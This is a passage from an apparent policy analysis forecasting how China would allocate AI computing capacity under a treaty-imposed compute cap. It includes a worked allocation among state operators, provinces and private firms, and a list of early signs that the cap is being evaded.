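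The signs that computing power will be concentrated in state hands are more specific. Nine days before Li spoke, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described the draft plan for a 2-trillion-yuan network, which state operators would mostly run and government bonds and state funds would mostly pay for. The sum leaves out what Alibaba and Tencent spend, and it was unclear how the network would work alongside their data centres. Li reports that China Mobile's chairman expects the company's AI capacity to double in each of the next two years. That would raise it from 112.7 EFLOPS in June to about 450, or 30 percent of the cap in the example. Officials have also reportedly intervened in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, allocates its production, so that Huawei's orders come first.

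These are plans and press reports, and a cap would force Beijing to rewrite most of the plans. They are still better evidence than Li's remark of how China would handle a shortage, because they show what officials do when chips are scarce. The market would probably set the hourly price of computing, and the state would decide most of the first allocation.

### A likely hybrid

Beijing would probably combine the routes, with grandfathering at the centre. In the example, it might act in this order:

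1. Keep 30 EFLOPS, or 2 percent of the cap, unallocated to cover errors and hardship cases.
2. Let laboratories and government users keep their 120.
3. Let the telecom operators keep their 230, on condition that they rent more of it to small users.
4. Give provinces a block of 200 for local centres, down from 485, and let them choose which centres to close.
5. Divide the remaining 920 among private firms in proportion to their registered chips, leaving large firms with 818 and start-ups with 102.

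Private firms would lose 32 percent, almost the same as the national cut. Local centres would lose 59 percent, which would free up capacity for everyone the state protects. Their block of 200 EFLOPS would be barely more than the 194 they use now, so some of their customers would have to move to the operators. Beijing could present this as an extension of its campaign against wasteful building, and few of the losers would be companies whose models it wants to show off.

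Companies could trade hours freely, but transfers of allowances would need approval.

The hybrid is fast because it needs only a register and simple arithmetic. It keeps the provinces involved without giving them control over ByteDance's chips, and a foreign inspector could follow most of it from a list. It is weakest in the provincial block, where hundreds of small centres would each have a reason to keep chips they were meant to scrap.

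The rare-earth quotas are the best evidence against this forecast. Once Beijing decided that rare earths were strategic, it concentrated the legal right to produce them in two state groups. AI chips under a treaty cap would be at least as strategic, and Beijing could question whether private companies should hold 61 percent of them. It could move their allowances to the operators, leaving Alibaba and DeepSeek to rent computing power.

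This is less likely in the first few years because private companies train China's best models, whereas mining ore did not require them. Moving hundreds of thousands of working chips would also interrupt services that hundreds of millions of people use. The objection is much stronger over a decade. As old chips wore out, officials could give the replacement allowances to the operators, and private firms would lose their share without any confiscation. The hybrid is therefore a forecast only of how the division would start.

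### Early signs of failure

Chinese officials or a treaty partner could watch for several warnings in the first year or two:

- Local centres report much higher use, but their electricity consumption barely changes.
- Provinces ask to correct their 2025 census returns upward and have no purchase records to support the change.
- Officials use up the 30 EFLOPS in reserve within months.
- Customers of the operators resell chip time at well above the regulated price.
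- A developer releases models that its registered and rented chips could not have trained in the time available.
- Chinese firms send more servers to Hong Kong or to countries outside the treaty while the count on the mainland falls on schedule.
- MIIT stops publishing the national total, which it has reported every quarter in 2026. Beijing might have other reasons, but a treaty partner should ask for an inspection.
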